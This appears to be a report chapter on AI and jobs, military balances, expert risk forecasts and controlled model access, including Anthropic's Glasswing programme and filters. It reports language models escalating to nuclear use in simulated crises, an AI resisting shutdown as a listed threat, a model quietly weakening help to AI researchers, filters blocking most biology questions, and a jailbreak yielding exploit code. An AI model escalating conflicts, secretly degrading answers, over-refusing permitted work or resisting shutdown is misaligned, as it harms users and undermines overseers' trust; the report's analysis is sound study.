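| AI replaces workers | Falls | Stalls or falls | Holds steady or rises |

Displacement has probably begun in an occupation if it fits the last row, if the firms that adopted AI first also cut staff first, and if employment stays down after interest rates fall. The young workers in the Stanford data fit part of this pattern. Their employment has fallen, but in the 2025 study their pay had hardly changed relative to that of others, and payroll records don't measure how much work the firms got done.

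Displacement will be harder to see because companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). A manager may keep a team that AI could partly replace while business is good, then cut it when falling sales can explain the layoffs. Goldman therefore thinks the layoffs expected this year are delayed, and it expects slow hiring and few dismissals to continue for another year (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*). Sceptics quoted in the same article think bosses keep people for reasons that have little to do with output, which might protect jobs for longer. The next recession will be a better test than any month of growth. If sales and output recover afterwards but jobs in marketing, customer service and programming do not, AI will be the most likely cause.

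Average wages could be the last figure to show trouble for workers, because in Korinek and Suh's model the workers' share of income starts to fall before wages do. If that share kept falling for several years, even as inflation and interest rates changed, it would be more worrying than a single record low.

Even the full pattern in graphic design would show only that AI had replaced graphic designers. The claim about superhuman AI is that human work in general would lose its value, so the jobs designers find next are better evidence than the ones they lost. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that people who lose jobs in exposed occupations already take about five weeks longer to find another, and that those aged 35 and over suffer most. That delay is painful, but most of these people can still expect to find work. If the wait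 kept growing, and people in many occupations could then find only worse-paid jobs, the economy would be running out of tasks that people can do more cheaply than machines.

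## Military balances: lessons from history and recent wars

Armed forces employ thousands of people to interpret photographs, plan supply routes and look for flaws in enemy software, and AI can already do some of this work. AI could upset the balance between states in two ways. It might spread to many states and armed groups, which would narrow the gap between the strong and the weak, or one state might get so far ahead that no rival could catch up. A policy that reduces one danger can increase the other. For example, if a government keeps its best military model secret, armed groups can't use it, but rival governments have more reason to fear it.

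### Cheap force in many hands

In June 2025 Ukraine's security service smuggled 117 small drones into Russia in lorries and used them to hit long-range bombers, some of a type that Russia no longer builds. If AI helped more states and groups to mount such raids, more of them could start a war. Nine nuclear-armed states make 36 possible pairs of enemies, but 50 states and groups capable of a serious drone or cyber attack would make 1,225. If one of the 50 were attacked anonymously, it would have 49 suspects and might retaliate against the wrong one. Generous and colleagues warn that deterrence could fail if victims can't confidently identify their attackers, since an attacker who expects to stay anonymous has little reason to fear retaliation.

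However, a state intelligence service ran the Ukrainian raid and took about a year and a half to prepare it. AI might have shortened the planning, but people would still have had to get the lorries across the border.

### Fear of a coming shift in power

A state that is falling behind may prefer to fight now, while it can still win. The political scientist James Fearon set out the logic in 1995. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100 to each of them, and war would cost each side 15. State A would win today with a probability of 60%, so fighting is worth 60 − 15 = 45 to A. If the rival's AI will soon cut that probability to 20%, the rival will later concede 35 at most, because it would rather fight than give up more. Both would gain from a lasting deal that gave each of them 50, but the rival would have no reason to keep to it once it was stronger. Leaving aside what A would enjoy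 in the meantime, attacking now pays if

p₁ − p₂ > c₁ + c₂

where p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning now and later, and c₁ and c₂ are the two sides' costs of war as shares of what is at stake. Here the shift is 40 points and the combined cost is 30, so A attacks. If A's chance fell only to 50%, the rival might still offer enough to keep the peace.

Nuclear weapons change the result by increasing the losses from war. If each side would lose 90 points in a war, their combined loss would be 180, more than the largest possible shift of 100. That protection lasts only as long as leaders believe both sides could still retaliate after a first strike.

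Fearon doubts that AI will remove states' ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, he argues that a state could disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks or smuggle small bombs past a perfect missile shield. An attacker would also have to destroy nearly every weapon at the first attempt, with no chance to rehearse. Karl Mueller replies in the same collection that leaders might attack out of fear even if a disarming strike were technically impossible.

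History gives some support to both views. German leaders accepted war in 1914 partly because they expected Russia to become too strong within a few years, though historians dispute how much this mattered. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union between 1945 and 1949, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. Three cases are not many, but they suggest that fear of a future rival does not lead to war by itself, and that an attack is more tempting when the target can't hit back hard.

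### Five problems and a triple risk

In testimony to the US Senate, Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, described the main dangers that RAND sees:

- One state might suddenly gain a decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack so thorough that the victim could not strike back in kind.
- Power might shift gradually towards states that adopt AI well. AI could, for example, favour forces that search over forces that hide, or large numbers of weapons over precise ones.
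- AI might act as a "malicious mentor" and guide people without expertise through the steps of making a dangerous weapon.
- An AI system might act independently and resist attempts to switch it off.
- The race might itself cause a war, because governments would act on what they believe about a rival's AI, and they could be wrong.

Mitre warned that progress on one problem could make another worse, according to NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). For instance, sharing a powerful model with every government would make a monopoly on a decisive weapon less likely, but it would also give more people access to AI that might teach them to build weapons of mass destruction. Fearon thinks the first two problems, decisive weapons and systemic shifts in power, are too unlikely to justify an intensive arms race or a pre-emptive attack. He worries more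 about the third, that AI could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three risks if the United States and China raced to build AI far cleverer than people. First, a country that starts the race could lose it. Second, the race could lead to war. Nobody can count AI the way they count missiles, so both sides might expect to win, and a state that was losing ground might let machines decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Third, people could lose control of the AI. A racing government would rather spend time and staff on getting ahead than on safety research, and the least careful competitor might then decide the outcome for everyone.

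Rendall and colleagues admit that the path to war is uncertain. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine them attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. Rendall and colleagues also find little public sign that China is racing to superintelligence, and they fear that American talk of a race could start one.

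Experts disagree about whether speed makes this worse. Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the uncertain period before very powerful AI arrives, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed makes developers neglect safety and security. Wide access might reduce the uncertainty Kreps fears, because a government can test a model its rival sells but not one its rival keeps secret.

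### Why inventors often lose their lead

States have rarely gained military power from access to a technology alone. In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz (2010) argues that a state needs both the money to buy or build an innovation and a military that can change how it recruits, trains and operates. Most of the examples in the table come from Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018).

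| Technology | Who had it | Who benefited |
|---|---|---|
| Railways, rifles and the telegraph | Every European country at about the same time | Prussia, which first combined them to move and direct armies quickly |
| Machine guns | At first one side, later both | Attackers at first, then defenders in the trenches of the First World War |
| Aircraft carriers | A few rich navies | Japan and the United States, although Britain invented them |
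| Stealth aircraft | Very few states | Mainly the United States |

Railways spread quickly because merchants as well as armies wanted them. Stealth technology spread more slowly because it was expensive and complicated and had no civilian customers. An organisation can also waste its own invention. Britain's navy invented the aircraft carrier, but its admirals had built their careers on battleships, so they used a carrier's aircraft mainly to spot targets for those ships. American and Japanese admirals used the aircraft to attack. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed.

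Horowitz described two possible futures for AI. If companies develop it for civilian customers and armies can adapt it, it will spread fast and no country will keep a large lead. If the best military uses need secret research or very expensive computers, the richest states will pull ahead. Open-weight models are only months behind the frontier, which fits the first future, but the richest states may still have an advantage because running many copies is expensive.

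The theory may be least reliable for armed groups. When Horowitz studied the spread of suicide bombing, he used a group's age to measure its rigidity, and critics replied in H-Diplo/ISSF that size would be a better measure. Unlike railways, AI might also help an organisation to change, for example by writing its training manuals. The organisation would still have to overcome resistance from people whose status depends on the old methods. Horowitz blames bureaucratic politics for the US military's failure to fund the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier by itself.

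### An adviser cannot supply the shells

A superhuman AI could advise a general where to send fuel, but the army would still need to have the fuel. Numbers would matter too. Lanchester's square law, a rule of thumb from the First World War, assumes that every weapon can fire at any enemy weapon. Fighting strength is then proportional to the quality of each weapon multiplied by the square of their number. A country with a third as many drones as its enemy would need each one to be nine times as effective to match its strength. If both sides used the same AI to improve their drones, the larger force would keep its advantage.

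The Industrial Revolution shows how far power can shift when production changes. In 1790 Europe and India each had about a quarter of the world's manufacturing output, and China had about a third. By 1900 Europe had 62%, China 6% and India less than 2%, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80% of the world's land, according to an article that CNAS (2021) republished. The workings of the steam engine were no secret by then, but countries also needed factories, capital and political independence to compete.

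Weapons also take a long time to build. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine, which will carry US nuclear missiles, began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class is supposed to serve until late this century. Generous and colleagues fear that AI could help an enemy find weaknesses in such weapons faster than the United States could modify them. As of November 2025, they knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority.

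### Maven and the school in Minab

The clearest recent example of AI in a major war comes from the United States, one of the countries with the most aircraft and missiles. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. In the 2026 war on Iran, US forces also used it to choose which unit should strike a target and to suggest routes and munitions, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Newsweek reported in November that Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That averages about one every 86 seconds, though many people worked at once and could have prepared some strikes in advance.

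On 28 February, the first day of the war, a missile hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 120 children. It was the deadliest reported strike of the war (Frankel, 2026, *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*). A preliminary US inquiry found that American forces were probably responsible. According to Just Security, the Defense Intelligence Agency still listed the building as a military target because it had once belonged to a naval base. Satellite images showed that the school had playgrounds and that a fence had separated it from the base by 2016.

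Reports differ on how much AI contributed:

- Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame people working from outdated information.
- Software alerts had repeatedly told staff to recheck old intelligence, but officials ignored them for "expediency", according to CNN's sources, whom The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites.
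- Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators blamed excessive use of Maven as well as bad intelligence and old images, according to the French article *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*.
- Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site. The retired general David Petraeus believes that a person made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

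Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not published its findings by late November. The wrong label predated the war by years, so a slower attack might also have hit the school. But people who can plan a strike in minutes have to choose to spend longer checking it, and the planners of this strike apparently did not. US Central Command has since tightened its procedures and now uses more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul*.

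Better software would not remove every such error. Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, Maven was correct less than 30% of the time. It may have improved since then. A Ukrainian drone developer told Air Force Times that automatic targeting finds less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. In Iran, Maven sped up the use of weapons that the United States already had. A country with the same software but no missiles could not have hit the targets it identified.

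### Crises with AI in charge

Governments might also ask AI whether to fight at all, a prospect introduced in *Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026). In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues simulated such decisions by having copies of the same language model govern eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each country could negotiate, arm, invade or use nuclear weapons, and a separate model described the consequences. All five models they tested escalated conflicts, sometimes suddenly. In rare cases, the models used nuclear weapons.

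Newer AI models did not clearly escalate less than older ones. In early 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in about 95% of the games. In another study, Max Lamparth and colleagues presented a simulated crisis between the United States and China to 214 national-security experts and to simulated teams of AI players. The AI players often made choices similar to the experts', but they could be more aggressive, and small changes to the scenario affected their decisions.

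We can't use these results to estimate the risk of a real war. Nobody dies in a simulation, the researchers choose which actions are available, and a model may escalate because it was trained on many stories in which crises end in war. Real leaders can also delay, consult allies or ignore the advice. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which human players, rather than AI models, discuss how the US government should respond to an imagined AI crisis. These exercises are better suited to studying how officials might argue than how an AI model would act.

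The simulations weaken the hope that AI would reliably be more cautious than people. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. A future officer might trust a false warning from an AI system. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz expects states to take fewer risks with automation if they are confident that their nuclear weapons would survive a first strike. AI that helped rivals track submarines and mobile missile launchers could reduce that confidence and make automation more tempting.

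### Which balances could change

Wide access to superhuman AI would most plausibly shift the balance in contests where skilled mental work is scarce and equipment is cheap, such as hacking, spying and raids with small drones. Weak states and armed groups could then do more damage to stronger enemies, though not necessarily defeat them. A government that relied for its security on its enemies' lack of engineers would be especially exposed.

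Conquering territory, controlling the sea and fighting a long war depend heavily on factories, fuel and trained troops. If everyone had the same AI, the side that could replace its losses would usually keep its advantage. The nuclear balance also depends on physical weapons, and AI is more likely to upset it by causing fear or a false alarm than by making a first strike reliable.

AI that was superhuman in the strong sense could eventually design and run the factories too. But it would need energy, minerals and many computers, so it would add most to the power of the states that already had them. Giving everyone a subscription to the AI would do little to narrow the gap between those states and the rest.

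## Expert forecasts and surveys

Most predictions about superhuman AI can't be checked yet, but forecasts of the Active Site laboratory trial can be. The trial's organisers wanted forecasts before the results came in, so Parry and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions on other subjects). They asked what share of novices would complete all three core tasks, with and without AI. The forecasts in the table are medians.

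| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 7% | 5% |

Respondents overall expected about five times as many successes with AI as there were. The virologists knew the work best and were furthest off, but they seem to have misjudged how well novices would do more than how much AI would help them. Their medians imply that AI would make a novice 1.3 times as likely to finish, close to the trial's combined estimate of 1.32, while the superforecasters' medians imply twice as likely. The virologists' close match may be luck, since the combined estimate is very uncertain and the differences between the groups' forecasts were not statistically significant.

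### The risk of a human-caused epidemic

Parry and colleagues also asked how likely people were to cause, by accident or on purpose, an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the respondents learned the trial's results and answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%.

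That is a small change after such a large surprise. Perhaps respondents thought most of the risk came from laboratory accidents and trained people, whom the trial did not test. They did think novices mattered somewhat. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk was 0.7% if 25% of novices in a hypothetical 2026 trial succeeded with AI and 5% without, and 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded.

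The forecasters didn't expect such results soon. Their median forecast for the AI group was 7% in a 2026 trial and 11% in 2030. Those figures look low if Rodriguez and colleagues are right that the 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held novices back.

A yearly risk of 0.3% adds up to about 3% over ten years. In the simple model of misuse, the ten-year risk was 1.5% when only skilled people had the means, and near certainty when a billion users did. The forecasters evidently expect far fewer successful attacks from a billion people with chatbots than in the model's billion-user case.

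An earlier FRI study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert also put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, but thought it would rise to 1.5% if AI reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The experts answered before the Active Site trial and might put less weight on a test score now.

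### A Delphi study of 24 risks

In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions several times without knowing who gave which answer. After each round, the organisers show everyone the spread of answers and the reasons behind them, and experts can revise their answers. Anonymity makes people less likely to defer to a famous colleague, and sharing reasons helps clear up disagreements that come from reading a question differently.

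*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. For each risk in their own field, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the following five years. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would carry on as they were, and once assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

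The table shows the average probability of catastrophic harm for the five risks that experts rated most severe.

| Risk | No new measures | Pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% |

"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers deliberate use of AI to do harm. "Dangerous capabilities" is broader and includes harm from accidents or from an AI system's own actions. Even with pragmatic measures, the estimated chance of inequality and unemployment causing a catastrophe was 11%.

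The experts were almost as worried about a few people controlling AI as about many people misusing it. The confidence intervals for the two risks overlap heavily (12% to 25% for power centralisation and 15% to 28% for weapons and cyberattacks), so the results don't show whether wide or restricted access is more dangerous.

Experts assigned the main responsibility for nearly every risk to developers of general-purpose AI and to public bodies such as governments, regulators and standards organisations. They rated users and the general public as the most vulnerable, but only minimally to moderately responsible. Saeri and colleagues argue that a safeguard in the model can reduce many risks at once, whereas users would often act too late. They doubt that developers will do enough voluntarily, because a company that slows down for safety bears the burden alone but shares the benefit with everyone.

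The study does not show which measures would work. Saeri and colleagues described "pragmatic" efforts only briefly, so each expert may have imagined a different set of policies. The fall from 21.5% to 12% therefore shows only that experts think something can be done about dangerous capabilities.

Saeri and colleagues counted harm as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable damage to something like democracy. A loss of $100 billion is less than a thousandth of what the world produces in a year. The financial threshold was originally $10 billion, but they raised it after a pilot test because some of the risks already cost more than that every year. An expert could therefore have given weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance of causing catastrophic harm while thinking mostly of expensive computer crime.

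### Economists on jobs and pay

Economists mostly expect gradual change. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists between October 2025 and February 2026 for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). They asked about labour force participation in the United States, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, which was about 62%. The median economist expected it to fall to 61% in 2030 and 58.3% in 2050, partly because the population is ageing.

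The economists also gave an average 14% chance to a "rapid" scenario in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. Even then, the median economist expected 55% of adults to be in the labour force in 2050, compared with 59.2% if AI progressed slowly. In a population of about 270 million adults, that 4.2-percentage-point gap is roughly 11 million people, which Karger and colleagues round to 10 million lost jobs.

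The rapid scenario comes close to superhuman AI in the strong sense, but these forecasts are far milder than the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model. One reason is that economists expect slow adoption. To explain their modest growth forecasts, they most often pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity much. Pay was also not among the survey's main questions, and people could stay in work while their wages collapsed.

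In May 2026 the University of Chicago's Clark Center polled about 40 leading economists, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026). Almost two-thirds were uncertain whether AI would substantially raise unemployment in rich countries within ten years, a quarter thought it would not, and fewer than 10% thought it would. But more than half expected AI to reduce the earning potential of many highly skilled workers.

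Erik Hurst and James Stock both commented to the Clark Center that displaced workers were more likely to leave the labour force than to be counted as unemployed, so the unemployment question may not have captured what some respondents fear.

Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of a job-search site, sponsored a survey of up to 120 economists and labour-market experts in July. Of the respondents, 52% expected AI to be at least a mild drag on employment over the next year, while 35% expected it to create jobs overall. For graduates, 57% expected AI to lower wages, compared with 34% for workers without a degree. When respondents named the occupations likely to lose and gain the most jobs from AI, software development was near the top of both lists.

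### How past forecasts turned out

FRI has also scored a tournament it held in 2022, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that the two groups did about equally well overall, and much better than educated members of the public.

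Both groups underestimated AI, however. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their predictions with the scores that AI models actually reached on three tests, called MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. Experts had given those outcomes probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44%. Superforecasters had given them 9%, 7% and 20%. Multiplying each group's three probabilities together suggests that experts thought the combined result about 17 times as likely as superforecasters did. (That exaggerates the gap somewhat, because a single advance in AI can raise all three scores.)

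Superforecasters came closest on the Active Site laboratory trial and did worst on the AI tests. They may expect little to change, an approach that tends to be accurate when conditions are stable. If so, their success on the trial is weak evidence that they would predict a sudden rise in AI's usefulness to attackers.

Unemployment forecasts, by contrast, were too high. In late 2025, a National Association for Business Economics survey of 42 forecasters put the 2026 rate at 4.5%, according to CFO Dive. Indeed's panel expected about 4.4% by the end of the year. The rate in November was 4.0%, partly because people had left the labour force, as Hurst and Stock would have predicted.

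Amodei made a much bolder forecast in 2025, suggesting that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years. In July 2026, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that he saw no significant effect on the US labour market, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*. That headline is premature, because Amodei's forecast runs until 2030.

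Forecasts about AI also go out of date quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute has run a regular panel of AI experts since June 2025. In the eighth survey, it asked them to update a forecast from the first survey about how AI would affect society by 2040 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*). The Delphi experts gave their final answers in November 2025, before Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, so their figure for weapons and cyberattacks may already be out of date.

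### Who answers and what the median hides

The choice of respondents can determine a survey's result. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, October 2026) compared staff at Anthropic with other Americans. 91% of staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. Anthropic's staff see new models early, but they also chose to work on AI and their employer profits from it.

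Surveys of independent experts have a milder version of this problem. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and only about 3% completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. Some of the experts in Saeri and colleagues' survey had volunteered, and may worry more about AI risks than other experts do. The experts in that survey also rated only the risks they specialised in.

A single figure can hide wide disagreement. Parry and colleagues report a median of 0.3% for the risk of an outbreak in 2028, but a quarter of the group said 0.005% or less and another quarter said 1% or more. If five experts put a risk at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 20%, the median is 0.3% but the mean is 4.3%, because of the one high estimate. Saeri and colleagues report means, so a few very worried experts could have raised those figures a great deal.

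The economists' forecasts have a similarly wide spread around their moderate medians. Karger and colleagues combined the full range of forecasts for the rapid scenario and found about a one in seven chance that labor force participation would fall below 45% by 2050, which would mean tens of millions of people leaving the workforce. The economists disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how fast AI would improve, so better AI tests won't bring their forecasts much closer together.

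Nobody can score forecasts of rare disasters in a reasonable time. If the yearly risk of an epidemic is 0.3%, there is a 94% chance of getting through 20 years without one. If the risk is five times higher, at 1.5%, the chance is still 74%. Twenty years without an epidemic would therefore barely help us tell which estimate was right.

### Where forecasts clash with other evidence

The low epidemic forecasts fit the records of misuse, which include no mass-casualty attack with AI. They also fit the laboratory trial, but partly because some forecasters lowered their estimates after seeing it. The panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* expects the largest technology companies to keep hiring very few beginners. This agrees with the Stanford finding that young workers have fared worse in occupations exposed to AI.

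The forecasts of lower pay for skilled workers have less support. The 2025 Stanford study found hardly any change in young workers' relative pay. Chad Syverson, another member of the Clark Center panel, said the early research showed no sign that skilled workers' earning potential had fallen. Economists may still be right to expect a fall, because wages in Korinek and Suh's model peak shortly before they collapse.

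In Saeri and colleagues' study, 22% of experts named disinformation and influence among their top three concerns, but most of the influence operations that Anthropic caught had hardly any real readers. The company's records are too limited to prove the experts wrong.

A recession would give economists a better test of whether AI is replacing workers, but one may not come soon. In a survey dated 30 November 2026, macroeconomists most often expected the next US recession to begin in 2029 or later, and thought a collapse in AI spending was the most likely cause, according to Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026). Such a collapse would make the test's results harder to interpret, because builders and engineers would lose data-centre work while other employers were deciding whether AI could replace their staff.

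## Controlled access: what it has achieved and where it leaks

The experts in Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study gave AI developers much of the responsibility for preventing harm. Developers try to prevent it mainly through controlled access, which lets people use a model only through a service that can check who they are, limit what they do and cut them off. The best-documented case is Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that completed a simulated attack on a corporate network. Anthropic kept models of this class from the public for four months. Two months later, anyone could download a Chinese model that nearly matched them at exploiting software flaws.

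### Layers of control

Controlled access begins with a company keeping its model's weights on its own servers, where customers can't retrain the model. The company then has to connect each request to a person. For an ordinary subscriber, it may have only an email address and a payment card. A business that wants a riskier model may have to show how it protects its accounts.

Anthropic filters requests and answers with smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that look for signs of misuse. In June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class model for general use, with filters that caught a wide range of requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. A weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered those requests instead, and the service told the user about the switch. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

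Filters also need computing power. On some Anthropic models, the filters against biological weapons make up close to 5% of running costs, according to Amodei, so a rival that left them out could charge slightly less. Amodei also says that biologists joke about how strict these safeguards are and that competitors use them as a selling point against his company (Constantin, 2026, *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*).

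An attacker can divide a project into requests that each look harmless, so the company also has to look for patterns over time. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. It says that it uses these records only for safety and that it logs each time an employee looks at them. Customers with confidential data, such as law firms and drug companies, have to decide whether to trust that promise.

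Finally, a company can lift some filters for people it has vetted. Claude Mythos 5 has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but lacks the cybersecurity filters, and only selected defenders could use it at launch.

People can sometimes get past filters with a jailbreak, a way of wording requests so that the model gives help it should refuse. Before Fable 5 launched, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a single jailbreak that would unlock a whole class of its harmful abilities, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks it probably can't prevent every such jailbreak. It aims to make them so slow and expensive that it can catch the attacker first.

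### Refusing the wrong people

Even an accurate filter blocks more honest requests than criminal ones, because so few users are criminals. Suppose a service receives a million security-related requests a day and 100 come from criminals. A filter that catches 99% of the criminal requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the others will block 99 criminal requests and about 10,000 honest ones. Anthropic deliberately adds to these errors by also blocking requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak has to get past a wider margin before it reaches anything dangerous.

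The filters affected biologists most. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, so the share of biologists' sessions affected must have been far above the 5% average. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that cut the number of biology requests going to a weaker model by about 85%. People could then ask about their symptoms or test results, but the filters still caught virology, toxicology and molecular design. A student revising for an exam could therefore get more help from Fable 5 than a scientist developing a vaccine. Anthropic has also introduced a verification programme that gives life scientists looser filters.

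Fable 5 also limited the help it gave to people developing frontier AI models, at first without telling them. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic. Fortune (2026) reported that the company later made the limits visible and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Users who don't know that an answer has been weakened may rely on it, whereas a visible refusal lets them complain or try another company.

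### Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February 2026, according to Constantin. It judged that they could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that no company yet had safeguards strong enough for a public release.

On 7 April Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview. The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use. The choice of partners makes sense, because when Microsoft fixes a flaw, every customer who installs the update is protected from it.

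Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model in an earlier version.

Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects for security flaws. Anyone can use the code from such projects, and they often depend on volunteers. The table shows what had happened to the serious flaws by 22 May.

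| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rated them serious | 6,202 |
| People had checked them | 1,752 |
| People confirmed they were real | 1,587 |
| People confirmed they were real and serious | 1,094 |
| Maintainers had received a report | 530 |
| Maintainers had patched them | 75 |

(The 530 include some flaws that maintainers asked to receive unchecked.)

Maintainers had patched only 14% of the serious flaws reported to them. They normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and for most of these flaws that period had barely begun. But several maintainers told Anthropic that they were overloaded, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. Companies that used a weaker Claude model on their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Those flaws were not necessarily serious, but the contrast suggests that having paid staff with authority over the code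 matters more than having the best model.

In June, Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, so the programme reached well under 1% of them. Anthropic, a private company, had consulted one government in deciding who counted as a defender.

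OpenAI set out to include more people with Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that began in February 2026. Individual security workers can verify their identity in return for fewer refusals, and companies can apply on behalf of whole teams. In April, OpenAI said it would expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and offered the most trusted of them a version of GPT-5.4 with fewer limits on security work. The programme can reach people Glasswing would miss, such as a consultant who protects small firms. But an identity check doesn't reveal what someone intends, and every extra account is one more that a criminal could steal. Anthropic now runs a similar verification programme alongside Glasswing.

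### Release, suspension and another pause

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, the company had considered all existing safeguards inadequate. Three days after the release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

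Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026). It restored Fable 5 on 1 July with a new filter that blocked the jailbreak technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. In the company's tests, even its small Haiku 4.5 model could write the same demonstration code. If that is right, the government shut down a worldwide service over a jailbreak that gave attackers no new capability.

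Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since begun drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would measure how much ability a jailbreak adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker must still do, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would presumably score low on added ability.

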